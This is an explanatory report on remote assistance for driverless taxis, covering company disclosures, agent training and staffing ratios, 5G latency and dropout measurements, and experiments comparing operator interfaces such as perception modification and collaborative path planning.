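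Both tools are for cars that have already stopped in a bad place, perhaps because nobody could identify what was in front of them. The tools don't help a car classify anything, but they make a stop less disruptive, so there is less reason to risk clearing a car to proceed when in doubt.

### Motional's figures for obstacles

Motional is the only one of the seven companies to publish a figure on obstacles. According to its letter, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were to help a car get past unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%.

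The 6% figure is a share of all requests, so it does not show how often the cars ask about obstacles. Suppose that in 2022 the cars made 100 requests over some distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same, obstacle requests would have to fall below one over the same distance to make up 6% of the total. The share would also be 6% if obstacle requests stayed at 90 and other requests rose from 10 to 1,410. The second case is far-fetched, but many less extreme combinations would give the same percentage. Like the other six companies, Motional did not disclose how often its vehicles ask for help.

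The company plausibly attributes the fall to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles, so the cars probably got better at driving round things they still could not identify.

Motional also differs from a fully driverless service because, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, its vehicles typically operate with a person on board to supervise. That person might deal with some problems before the car needs remote help, and the letter does not report such trips separately.

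Motional also uses its agents' work to improve the software. Plans that a person has reviewed can become training data, so that the car needs less help in similar situations later. This could reduce requests about obstacles across the fleet, but it could also spread an agent's mistake to other cars if nobody notices it.

### Choosing and training the agents

All the companies screen applicants, and most require a clean driving record. Waymo also tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which directly affect how well an agent can read camera images. An agent who confuses red and amber could misread a school bus, since many American school buses flash amber lights before they stop and red lights once they have stopped.

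About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, through contractors that Waymo supervises. They need upper-intermediate English and a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, and Waymo trains them in the road rules where its cars operate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that no other company has a substantial share of agents without an American licence. Motional exempts a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability. How much a licence matters depends on the question. An agent can recognise a plastic bag without knowing American traffic law, but may not know which lights on an American school bus matter without having driven near one.

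Training for remote agents varies by company. Motional's lasts about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility's trainees start with a bootcamp of several days and practise on simulations. After passing an assessment, they work with real vehicles, first off public roads and then on them. Waymo's trainees attend lectures on the automated driving system, watch experienced agents and practise on recordings of real events. They must pass a test for each type of request before handling it live, and all agents recertify every six months.

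Recorded events are good practice material because the trainer may know how the scene turned out. A trainer could show a picture of a concrete block that looks like a bag, and the trainee would learn straight away that it was a block, whereas an agent on a live shift may never find out what the object was.

Working hours vary by company. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's agents typically spend seven and a half hours in their seats. Waymo's example shifts last nine hours, but agents can log out when they are tired and the software reassigns their work. None of the companies offers evidence that its schedule keeps agents accurate.

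The companies also monitor how agents respond. Waymo measures each agent's correctness and handling time, and agents who make a mistake lose their certification until they have retrained. Motional tracks how many interactions are completed successfully and how long each one takes to connect and resolve. Tesla audits random cases, and May Mobility turns badly handled cases into simulations for training.

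None of these measures, as the companies describe them, distinguishes wrong clearances from needless refusals, which do far less harm. Measuring completed interactions could even favour wrong clearances. If an agent clears a path over a block and the car happens not to touch it, the trip continues and the interaction looks like a success. Measuring speed puts some pressure on agents to answer hastily, although Waymo's penalty for mistakes counteracts this. Audits help only if the auditor has better information than the agent had, such as pictures the car took as it drove past the object.

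### How many agents for how many cars

*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 remote agents, including the Event Response Team, are on duty worldwide at any given time. Waymo's fleet then had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives about 43 vehicles per agent, but some of those vehicles are charging, being cleaned or under repair. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 mph, roughly 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, or about 23 per agent. The ratio would be higher at busy times and lower at night, unless Waymo adjusts its staffing to match.

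Waymo employs more than 70 people to do this work, because 70 is the number on duty at one time. Covering 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people at 40 hours each, before holidays and training. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* mistakenly reported in September 2026 that Waymo employed only 70 agents. The same article gives a fleet of more than 3,800 vehicles. Dividing that by 70 would give 54 vehicles per agent, but it would combine a September fleet figure with a February staffing figure.

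The website Human Progress argues that 70 agents could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the software handled the vast majority of driving situations without human help. The numbers rule out people secretly driving all the cars, but they allow for frequent short requests. If each request took an agent 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, 70 agents could answer about 700,000 requests a week, or nearly two per ride. The true number may be far lower, but the staffing figure alone cannot establish that.

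Chinese companies publish their ratios of remote assistants to vehicles, usually as evidence of falling costs. WeRide reported with its 2025 results that its Chinese operations had gone from one assistant for every 10 vehicles in 2024 to one for every 40. It credits an upgraded assistance system and software that handles unusual situations better. Pony.ai's ratio went from 1:20 to 1:30, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026). Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. They have since loosened the rule.

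These ratios are hard to compare with Waymo's. Huxiu describes Pony.ai's staff as remote safety officers, who may be monitoring vehicles as well as answering their requests. A company can also reach 1:40 because its cars request less help or because they wait longer for it. WeRide says its cars request less help, but it publishes no waiting times that would rule out longer waits.

How a company distributes requests among its agents matters as much as the ratio of cars to agents. If every car made one request an hour and each took 30 seconds to answer, 40 cars would keep one agent busy for 20 minutes of each hour. If that agent served only those 40 cars, about a third of new requests would have to wait. If 70 agents shared 2,800 cars, as in Waymo's pool, the average workload would be the same, but all 70 would almost never be busy at once.

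This advantage disappears when the cars all need help for the same reason. In the example, the pool can answer three requests per car per hour. If a power cut knocks out traffic signals and the cars send requests faster than that, the queue keeps growing until the requests slow down or more agents log in. Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more of them, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Taking cars out of service is the surest of these measures, but it works slowly because cars already carrying passengers must finish their trips.

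## Delay and lost connections: measurements of the wireless link

Even if an agent is free immediately, the pictures take time to reach the agent and the reply takes time to reach the car. This normally adds a few tenths of a second, which matters little compared with the seconds a person needs to look and decide. But mobile networks sometimes delay pictures by several seconds or lose them.

### Where the time goes

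The car's computer compresses the camera pictures, and the car's modem sends them to a base station over the uplink. The network carries them to the remote centre, where a computer decodes and displays them. The request may wait in a queue until an agent is free. The agent studies the scene and answers. The reply returns over the downlink, and the car checks it against what its sensors detect before acting.

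The network often accounts for only a small part of the delay between camera and screen. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured an average delay of 202 milliseconds (ms) from camera to screen on an electric Kia Soul. A round trip over the network took 47 ms. If half of that was the trip from car to operator, the network contributed about 24 ms, and the camera, compression, decoding and display accounted for most of the rest.

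A newer network therefore has a limited effect on delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) compared 4G with 5G on a stationary vehicle. The median delay from camera to screen was 202 ms on 4G and 190 ms on 5G. With the delay between turning the remote steering wheel and the vehicle's response added, the totals were 516 and 498 ms.

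A request about a lump in the road might take 0.2 seconds for the pictures, 1 second in the queue, 4 seconds for the agent's judgement, 0.1 seconds for the reply and 0.1 seconds for the car's check. The response time is 5.4 seconds, of which the video and the link account for about a twentieth. The figures for the queue, the agent and the car's check are assumptions, since companies do not publish them, but the total is consistent with Waymo's "matter of seconds".

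Transmission delay also determines how old the picture is when the agent sees it. A delay of 0.2 seconds rarely matters, but after four seconds a pedestrian shown on the pavement could already be in front of the car.

### What the companies told the senator

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for the average and worst-case time between a car's request and the start of human interaction, and for the time between the person's input and the car acting on it. Most of the companies that provided figures gave transmission times instead, which leave out the time a request spends in the queue. The table shows the figures his office published, some of which came from later correspondence with its staff.

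| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, centres in the United States | 150 ms (median) | None published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | None published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
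| Tesla | None given | None given |

The companies may not all measure latency the same way. Motional's figure is much higher from car to agent than from agent to car, which would make sense if it included the time taken to compress and display video. Waymo's letter defines latency as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, which may exclude compression and display.

None of the figures in the table is high enough to make remote assistance clearly unsafe. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

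Waymo argues that the network route affects latency much more than physical distance does, and points out that its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that latency to the overseas centres is two-thirds higher. Distance does set a minimum, because light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and would need at least 55 ms to get from San Francisco to Manila. But the extra 100 ms each way to the overseas centres adds only 0.2 seconds to a response time of more than five seconds, so delay is a weak objection to overseas agents when the network is working normally.

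More seriously, the office describes the figures as averages, but Waymo gives medians. Half of Waymo's transmissions take longer than the median, and the company does not publish how much longer.

### Drive tests of 5G

*Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured these slower transmissions in and around Aalborg, Denmark. The test car carried two modems on different commercial 5G networks. Each modem sent 4 megabits per second (Mbit/s), enough for one compressed high-definition video stream. The table gives the one-way uplink delay within which 90%, 95% and 99% of packets (small blocks of data) arrived. The last column includes packets that never arrived.

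| Route and network | 90% | 95% | 99% | Later than 800 ms or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, network A | 39 ms | 214 ms | 275 ms | 0.1% |
| City, network B | 23 ms | 26 ms | 111 ms | 0.1% |
| Suburbs, network A | 51 ms | 169 ms | 594 ms | 0.8% |
| Suburbs, network B | 34 ms | 115 ms | 246 ms | 0.2% |
| Countryside, network A | 309 ms | 1,332 ms | Over 10 s | 7.5% |
| Countryside, network B | Over 10 s | Over 10 s | Over 10 s | 46.2% |

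Even in a city, a company could truthfully report a low median delay for a connection that sometimes has long delays. When the car sent only 1 Mbit/s over network A in the city, 90% of packets arrived within 41 ms, so the median was below 41 ms, but one in 20 packets took at least 735 ms.

In the countryside, the main limit was the car's transmitting power. The modem needs more power the farther the car is from a base station, but it can transmit at no more than about 0.2 watts. Once it reaches that limit, it can't compensate for a weaker signal, and more packets need resending. Delay and losses rose sharply when the received signal power fell below about −101 dBm (lower numbers mean a weaker signal).

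This affects the pictures more than the replies. On the same rural route, 99% of downlink packets arrived within 50 ms on network A and 133 ms on network B. However, the remote server sent back only the packets it had received, so the downlink figures leave out the moments when the uplink failed completely.

In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) also found that uplinks were much slower than downlinks. They drove about 70 laps of three loops in Minneapolis over roughly six months. Uplink rates on the three major American networks averaged between 47 and 78 Mbit/s, while downlink rates averaged between 263 and 570 Mbit/s. One camera needed about 8 Mbit/s, but a lidar with 64 laser beams needed 277. On T-Mobile's network, a full lidar sweep typically took about six seconds to arrive, and even a heavily thinned one took two.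 An agent is therefore unlikely to receive all the raw lidar points on an unclassified object in time to use them.

With one camera and efficient compression, fewer than 0.5% of frames took more than 100 ms after capture to be ready for display. The share rose to 13% when video from three cameras was merged into one stream.

The worst delays came in clusters. In one test with three cameras, the uplink rate fell sharply and the network delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds. Such episodes could last more than 30 seconds, and an agent who received a request during one would be working from outdated images throughout.

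Some of these episodes coincided with handovers, when the car switches from one base station to another. A typical handover raised the average frame delay from 48 to 89 ms, which hardly matters when a remote operator is answering a question about cones, but several handovers in quick succession could delay frames for seconds. When the car turned corners, it sometimes switched to a new base station and back within 15 seconds.

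Cars near one another also compete for the same uplink. When two vehicles streamed lidar data at once, the median delay more than doubled. If many cars stop in one district and request help at the same time, as happened during the San Francisco power cut, they may face slower video as well as a longer wait for an agent.

Neither team measured a robotaxi company's own connection. Fezeu and colleagues sent recorded sensor data through smartphones. A car with roof antennas might get a better connection, although the Danish car had eight and still lost its connection in the countryside.

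### Using more than one network

A car with modems on two networks can send every packet over both and use whichever copy arrives first. It can also split the packets between them, or switch when one network deteriorates. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues compared these methods by replaying recordings from a second day on the rural route, when both networks worked better than they had in the first test.

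| Method, at 4 Mbit/s | 95% arrived within | 99% arrived within | Later than 800 ms or lost | Extra data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A only | 283 ms | 1,952 ms | 2.8% | None |
| Network B only | 1,941 ms | Over 10 s | 8.8% | None |
| Split packets between both | 221 ms | Over 10 s | 2.7% | None |
| Switch from A when its signal is weak | 281 ms | 2,497 ms | 3.1% | None |
| Switch from A when it is slow | 152 ms | 1,099 ms | 1.4% | None |
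| Use A, and copy packets to B when A is slow | 81 ms | 207 ms | 0.01% | 8% |
| Send every packet over both | 53 ms | 185 ms | 0.004% | 100% |

Splitting the packets barely improved reliability because part of the video still depended on the weaker network. Switching according to signal strength was slightly worse than staying on network A because it sometimes moved the video to an even less reliable network. Copying packets only when network A was slow gave nearly all the benefit of copying every packet and added only 8% to the data sent.

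Copying worked because the two networks were rarely slow at the same time. Network A's delay exceeded 150 ms in 8.4% of samples, and network B's in 15.3%. If the slow periods had been unrelated, both networks would have been slow at once in about 1.3% of samples, and the measured figure was 1.6%. But these measurements come from one route on one day. In the countryside, rival operators often put their equipment on the same mast, so damage to that mast could disconnect the car from both networks.

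Fezeu and colleagues tried switching between T-Mobile and Verizon in Minneapolis. In their one example, the total frame delay stayed below 100 ms except when the uplink rate dropped suddenly.

### Sending less video

A car can also lower the video quality when the connection weakens. On the rural route, 99% of packets on network A arrived within 1,952 ms at 4 Mbit/s, and within 93 ms when the rate was cut to 0.25 Mbit/s.

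Heavy compression removes fine detail that an agent may need to distinguish a pale plastic bag from a concrete block. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues describe rates of 0.5 Mbit/s and below as a highly degraded fallback. A stopped car could send a few sharp still pictures instead. A half-megabyte picture would take one second to send at 4 Mbit/s, or 16 seconds at 0.25 Mbit/s. Still pictures would work better for a bag than for a flashing light, which may be dark in a single picture.

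Fezeu and colleagues tested WebRTC, a live video system that adjusts its data rate to suit the connection. Its median frame delay was about 30% lower than that of a system without this feature. In one test, however, it took about ten seconds to respond to a sudden drop in capacity, too late to prevent unsent frames from building up in the car.

### Predicting dead zones, and satellites

Robotaxis drive the same streets repeatedly, so a company could map where the signal usually fails. A car could then avoid those places or request help before entering one. The sharp deterioration below −101 dBm suggests that such a map would be useful, although the map would not predict a sudden rush of other users. Fezeu and colleagues propose a related idea, in which the network uses the car's planned path to avoid needless handovers, but they did not test it.

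Satellites can cover places without base stations, but they need a clear view of the sky. Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen (2025), in *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, drove around Copenhagen with terminals for two satellite services, Starlink and OneWeb, and modems for two 5G networks. In the city centre, the satellite services had outage rates of roughly 12% to 21%. Using both together cut the outage rate to 2%, close to the rate expected if their failures were unrelated.

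A 2% outage rate is still poor compared with the Danish city results, where 0.1% of packets were lost or more than 800 ms late at 4 Mbit/s, though the two studies define failure differently. The satellite equipment is also bulky. The OneWeb terminal was almost 90 cm square, and the Starlink antenna was about 51 by 30 cm. Satellites therefore seem more useful for lorries on open roads, or when a disaster disables the ground network, than for everyday robotaxi trips.

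Cars can also connect to roadside equipment by short-range radio. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) tested one such system, ITS-G5, alongside 5G in Modena, Italy, and recommends combining the two. This option works only where there are roadside units.

### How long a moving car can wait

A car travelling at 35 mph covers 15.6 metres per second, so in a 250 ms delay it moves 3.9 metres, about the length of a small car. That delay would matter if a remote agent were steering, but when the agent is answering a question, the total response time matters much more.

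Suppose the car detects an unclassified object 100 metres ahead and is willing to brake at 3 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

15.6² / (2 × 3) ≈ 41 metres

The car can therefore hold its speed for the first 59 metres, which takes 3.8 seconds. A link delay of 250 ms each way leaves 3.3 seconds for the queue, the agent and the car's check, and a delay of 150 ms each way leaves 3.5 seconds. The 5.4-second response in the earlier example would be too late in either case.

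The car gets much more time if it starts slowing at once. Braking steadily at about 1.2 m/s², it would take 12.8 seconds to cover the 100 metres and stop just short of the object. A reply after 5.4 seconds would arrive with the car at about 20 mph and some 33 metres from the object. If the reply was a correct "clear", the car could speed up again without stopping. Gentle early braking also gives the driver behind more warning.

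Higher speeds leave less time. At 45 mph the car could hold its speed for only 1.6 seconds before braking at 3 m/s², or slow steadily to a stop over 9.9 seconds. At 65 mph it would need 141 metres to stop at 3 m/s², which is more than the distance available, so it would have to brake harder than that immediately.

An agent can therefore help a moving car when the car detects something well in advance, such as a line of cones 300 metres away. At 35 mph, the agent has almost 17 seconds before the car has to brake at 3 m/s². The agent can also answer when the car has a safe alternative, such as taking another street. But if the object is in the lane and close, or the car cannot proceed without permission, the car should slow immediately and prepare to stop. Motional similarly writes in its letter that most remote interactions take place when the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo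 says its requests are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time.

Even if the car stops to wait, the remote agent's answer may be unsafe, because some things change while the agent is thinking. A plastic bag will still be a plastic bag five seconds later, even if the wind has moved it, but a school bus can switch on its red lights in that time. A reply that was correct for the picture the agent saw may then be wrong by the time the car acts on it.

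### When the link fails during a request

If the connection fails before the reply arrives, the car has to act on its own. Waymo says its cars, like Zoox's, can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If one of Waymo's centres fails, the company's system automatically reassigns the work to another, and agents have instructions to escalate significant delays.

These plans work best if the car can still move. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that they assume the car can reach a safe position without an agent's guidance. A car that has stopped for an unclassified object may have no free lane beside it, and would then be stuck if it lost the link. If it is also in a dead zone, waiting won't restore the connection. The car may have to reverse, or someone may have to go out to it.

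The company also has to decide how long the car should wait before treating the link as lost. A two-second limit could make the car pull over unnecessarily during a brief run of handovers, while a one-minute limit could leave it blocking a lane throughout one of the 30-second disruptions seen in Minneapolis. None of the companies gives a limit in its letters.

When a lost connection recovers, it may deliver an answer about a scene that has since changed. The car's own check should catch a pedestrian who has stepped into the path, but not a change in a signal it cannot read. A time limit on answers, such as May Mobility's block on expired commands, protects against both if it is short enough.

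The time limit should run from when the camera took the picture. Suppose the video arrives four seconds late and the agent takes three more to answer. If the car counts from the agent's reply, the answer seems new even though it is based on a picture more than seven seconds old. The agent may not notice the delay either, because a video player waiting for the next frame often keeps showing the last one, and a frozen picture of an empty street looks much like a live one. Showing the picture's age on the agent's screen would make the delay visible, and sending the capture time back with the reply would let the car reject an outdated answer.

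## Experiments with remote operators: speed, accuracy and awareness of the scene

Once the pictures arrive, most of the remaining response time is usually spent by the agent taking in an unfamiliar scene, deciding what it means and entering an answer. Researchers have timed this work in laboratories, but they have much less evidence about how often people answer wrongly. The clearest evidence on errors concerns gaps in traffic rather than objects the car cannot classify.

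### Correcting what the car perceives

Perception modification is the method that best fits an unclassified object. The agent corrects the car's map of its surroundings, and the car does all the driving. *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (Feiler and Diermeyer, 2021) presented the method for cars that have stopped because of a false detection or a harmless object, such as packaging, a small branch or a steaming drain cover.

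They argue that when a car finds no path although one exists, its perception is probably at fault, because planning software usually searches all the free space the car has detected. Asking a person to draw a path would then achieve little, since the car would still detect an obstacle in the way.

The car sends the agent its video, its planned path and two descriptions of its surroundings. One is a list of detected objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. The other is an occupancy grid, which divides the ground into small squares and records which contain something. The agent sees all this combined in a three-dimensional view. The agent clicks on the ground to draw a polygon around the area that is safe to drive through, and software in the car tags every detection inside it as "ignored". The planner then works from the corrected data.

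In planning mode, the car only calculates and displays its new path, so that the agent can check the effect of the correction. It follows the path once the agent switches to driving mode. The agent then has to keep watching the marked area and withdraw the marking if the area stops being safe. Feiler and Diermeyer recommend limiting the car's speed to leave time for this.

In their version, the agent can only mark an area as drivable. Majstorović and colleagues give a broader description, in which the car treats the marked polygon as either free space or an obstacle. An agent could then mark a lane as an obstacle when a row of cones is meant to close it.

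Feiler and Diermeyer tried the method on five cases in a simulator. In three, the car had stopped for an object that did not exist but appeared in the object list, the grid or both. In the fourth, there was a false detection one metre in front of a real object, and in the fifth, the obstacle was real. The method got the car moving when the stop was unnecessary, and the operators recognised when stopping was justified. The paper does not report the number of participants, times or error rates, so it shows only that the method can work.

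The false detections were also easier to judge than most unclassified objects. The researchers added them to the car's data without putting anything in the simulated street, so the video presumably showed an empty road. An operator can recognize an empty road much more easily than they can tell a pale plastic bag from a concrete block.

### When the ignored obstacle is real

With most kinds of remote assistance, the car can still stop for anything it detects. Perception modification removes this protection inside the polygon, because it is meant to make the car ignore a detection. If an agent marks a concrete block as drivable, the planner will treat the space as empty.

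An agent who judges the object correctly can still draw the polygon badly. Suppose the agent clicks on a picture that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, taken by a camera two metres above the road. A vertical error of five pixels would move a point on the ground 20 metres away by about a metre. In Feiler and Diermeyer's fourth case, an error of that size would be enough for the polygon to include the real object. A three-dimensional view and a preview of the path make such errors easier to notice.

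The scene can also change after the agent has answered. The design ignores detections based on their location, so it would apparently also ignore a pedestrian who walked into the polygon. Protecting the pedestrian would then depend on the agent withdrawing the answer. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the agent 1.5 seconds to react and the command 0.1 seconds to return, the car travels 5 metres at 10 km/h, or 15 metres at 30 km/h, before it receives the withdrawal.

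A safer version might ignore only the object that the agent examined, and cancel the correction if that object moved or anything else appeared nearby. This would be simpler with the object list than with the grid, whose squares may show only that something is there. Kerbl and Diermeyer have since extended the method and built a proof of concept (*How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*, 2026).

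### Drawing a path or choosing one

In waypoint guidance, the agent clicks a series of points on a map or camera image. The car fits a path to these points but can leave it to avoid anything it detects, so a carelessly placed point is less dangerous than a carelessly drawn polygon.

Collaborative planning gives the agent less to do. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) describes a car that looks for a new path when its normal rules leave it stuck. It temporarily considers driving through places it usually avoids, such as bus driveways, parking areas and pavements, or crossing a solid line. It then offers the agent up to about three paths, lists the exceptions each one requires and highlights its preferred path in green. The agent chooses one, and the car checks the choice and can still stop at any time.

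The car ranks the routes by giving each section of road a cost:

cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ / preference

The weights w₁ and w₂ balance route length against acceptability, and a higher preference value means a more acceptable place to drive. As published, a section's preference value is the sum of the values for all its exceptions. Suppose a bus driveway has a value of 5 and crossing a solid line has a value of 1. A section with both scores 6, so it ranks above an equally long section with only the bus driveway. Engineers would presumably want the opposite, and an agent who accepted the green path without checking it would not catch the problem.

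This method does not require anyone to identify the object if there is room to go round it. Majstorović and Diermeyer demonstrated it in two simulators. In one scene the car offered two paths round an obstacle, and in the other it offered a single path that needed two exceptions. They left tests with human operators for later work.

### What eight experts expected

Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues compared these methods with three kinds of remote driving in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024). They based their scenarios partly on Californian records of test cars whose automated driving had disengaged. In the year to November 2021, object detection was the most common cause, accounting for 708 of 2,629 cases.

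Eight specialists from universities and companies watched simulated recordings of five scenarios. After each scenario, they had 20 minutes to rate six methods on a five-point scale, then a 10-minute discussion. They also ranked the methods, and the table gives these ranks, with 1 as the best.

| Method | False detection in a one-way street | Unmapped roadworks | Badly parked car at a junction | Double-parked car beside a solid line | Left turn across busy traffic |
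|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| Collaborative planning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | 3 | 2 | 4 (tied) | 4 | 3 |
| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Shared control | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Direct control | 4 | 4 | 4 (tied) | 5 | 2 |

Perception modification ranked first for the false detection but last for the roadworks and the left turn. Half of the experts thought it could not solve the left turn because it was unclear which part of the car's perception the agent should correct. Shared control, in which a person drives while software prevents collisions, showed the opposite pattern. The software would try to avoid the falsely detected obstacle, so Brecht and colleagues recommend letting the driver overrule it.

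Shared control ranked first overall because it suits many situations. Perception modification and collaborative planning tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend that companies build all three.

The experts expected perception modification to be the quickest method, the least mentally demanding and the least sensitive to a poor connection. They ranked it third for the risk created by a mistaken input, behind collaborative planning and waypoint guidance. They argued that an agent who does less has less opportunity to cause harm. This argument is only partly convincing, because a single wrong polygon can remove a real obstacle from the car's map.

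The high rating for speed also depends on the experts' assumption that the agent could disconnect as soon as the car had the correction. Feiler and Diermeyer, however, require the agent to keep watching while the car drives through the marked area. An agent who has moved on to another car cannot withdraw the marking. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that they did not settle whether the agent must monitor the manoeuvre or how long a correction should remain valid.

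None of the experts in the workshop used a working version of any method, so the rankings are informed predictions. The same paper's review of earlier work found only one experiment that compared perception modification with direct control. Feiler's doctoral dissertation, *Modifizierung der maschinellen Wahrnehmung mittels Teleassistenz* (2022), tested both and found that perception modification put less mental load on operators. According to Brecht and colleagues, the measurements included decision times, heartbeat intervals, skin conductance and a questionnaire. A lower load is useful over a long shift, but it does not mean that operators are right more often.

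### How long an agent needs

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml timed people using three methods of assistance. They recruited 18 licensed drivers aged 19 to 35 and showed them six scenes that the researchers had filmed from a car on a rainy day, including junctions, narrow streets and roadworks. Each participant sat in front of three screens showing the video, information about the car and a simplified overhead drawing with the obstacle as a blue rectangle.

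Every participant handled all six scenes with each method, after three practice trials. For perception modification, they pressed one of three buttons, "free", "static object" or "dynamic object", without drawing a polygon. For the other methods, they used a touch pen to draw a path or tap waypoints. Timing started when they accepted the request and stopped when they submitted the answer.

| Method | Average time | Standard deviation | Average workload (1 is low, 21 is high) |
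|---|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | 28.1 s | 6.8 s | 5.0 |
| Drawing a path | 33.6 s | 13.5 s | 6.9 |
| Setting waypoints | 36.3 s | 14.8 s | 6.2 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. Drawing a path took only 5.5 seconds longer on average than pressing a button, so the participants probably spent most of the time watching the video and working out what was happening. If so, simplifying the controls further would save little time.

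The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in workload, but in its results section the combined workload score was significantly lower for perception modification than for either alternative. Nick and colleagues also analysed six aspects of workload separately, such as mental demand and frustration, and found no significant difference between any two methods on these. The sample may have been too small to detect modest differences in single aspects.

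An average of 28 seconds is much longer than the four seconds allowed for the agent's judgement in the earlier example. Even a car that slowed gently from 35 mph for a lump 100 metres ahead would have stopped well before a typical participant in this study answered. Trained agents who handle one type of question all day should be faster, and Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" suggests they are. But a company's average can include many trivial questions, such as whether the car is empty.

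The study may understate how long remote agents take when they see a scene for the first time. Each participant saw the same six scenes three times, so two-thirds of the answers concerned a street they had already seen. Response times fell over the session. Some scenes also took longer at first, especially those involving vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, probably because participants had to judge where someone was going as well as what was in the way.

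The participants had no other duties, and each new request arrived three to eight seconds after they had finished the last. A real agent may receive a request after a long idle period or immediately after a difficult one. The study measured performance by reaction time and interaction time and did not score accuracy, so a participant who quickly called a solid object "free" would have improved the average times.

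### Fog, added graphics and camera position

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have measured the consequences of bad answers more directly. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which participants decided when an automated vehicle could make a complex left turn. Some saw the video alone, and some saw it with three-dimensional boxes drawn around the relevant road users from sensor data. Participants had fewer collisions with the boxes and better situation awareness, meaning they knew more about what was around the car and what it was doing. The boxes helped most in fog when participants had a moderate mental workload.

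Schrank and colleagues then tested 37 people at a simulated city junction, with and without fog and boxes. Participants saw the scene from the driver's position, from above and behind the car, or from directly overhead. The boxes again compensated for poor visibility. Camera position affected how long people took to decide, but the best position depended on the scenario.

Lidar can also help without boxes when the video is poor. In *Assisting the Remote Assistant*, Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl (2024) overlaid real driving footage with lidar points in different colours for vehicles, pedestrians and other categories. In an online test, people understood scenes with poor visibility better with the coloured points.

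These results apply only partly to an unclassified object. The lidar colours depend on the category the software has assigned to each object, and an unclassified object has none. The software could accurately show only a plain box with the object's position and size, which would help an agent find a grey block in fog but not identify it. If the software instead wrongly coloured the object as harmless litter, the display could mislead the agent too.

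The choice of camera view involves a similar compromise. Earlier research reviewed by Schrank and colleagues suggests people recognise objects best from the driver's position but judge distances better from overhead. An overhead view also hides an object's height, which is one of the main clues to whether the car can drive over it. This view would probably be more useful for a confusing arrangement of cones, where the agent already knows what the objects are and needs to see how they line up.

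### Suggestions and the wording of the question

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without giving enough weight to other evidence. A remote agent sees many such suggestions, including a path highlighted in green, a box around one road user but not another, and the car's tentative label for an object. Correct suggestions speed up the work. To measure the harm done by wrong ones, researchers would have to include deliberate mistakes and compare the answers with those of people who saw the same scenes without suggestions.

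An agent's answer is much less informative if the agent even occasionally accepts a suggested answer without looking. In the earlier example, the agent was wrong 2% of the time, so the reply "clear" divided the odds that the object was solid by 49. Suppose the screen displays the suggestion "clear", and the agent accepts it without looking 20% of the time. The agent would then say "clear" for 98.4% of harmless objects, but also for 21.6% of solid ones (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02), so the reply would divide the odds by only about 4.6. If the object initially had a 10% chance of being solid, that chance would fall to 2.4% instead of 0.2%, and the car should stay stopped.

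A company could reduce this effect by hiding the car's guess until the agent has answered. The agent would then lose some useful information and might take longer to answer. When the car is stopped, a judgement independent of the software's seems worth a few extra seconds.

The wording of the question determines how much the agent has to judge. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a prototype that displays the message "Detection situation unclear" and the question "Can vehicle proceed?". If the agent chooses "Yes, allow further travel", a window appears for checking the prerequisites. To answer this broad question, the agent must decide what the object is, whether it matters and whether the rest of the road is clear. The extra window gives the agent a chance to reconsider, although someone who sees it many times a day may click through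 without reading it.

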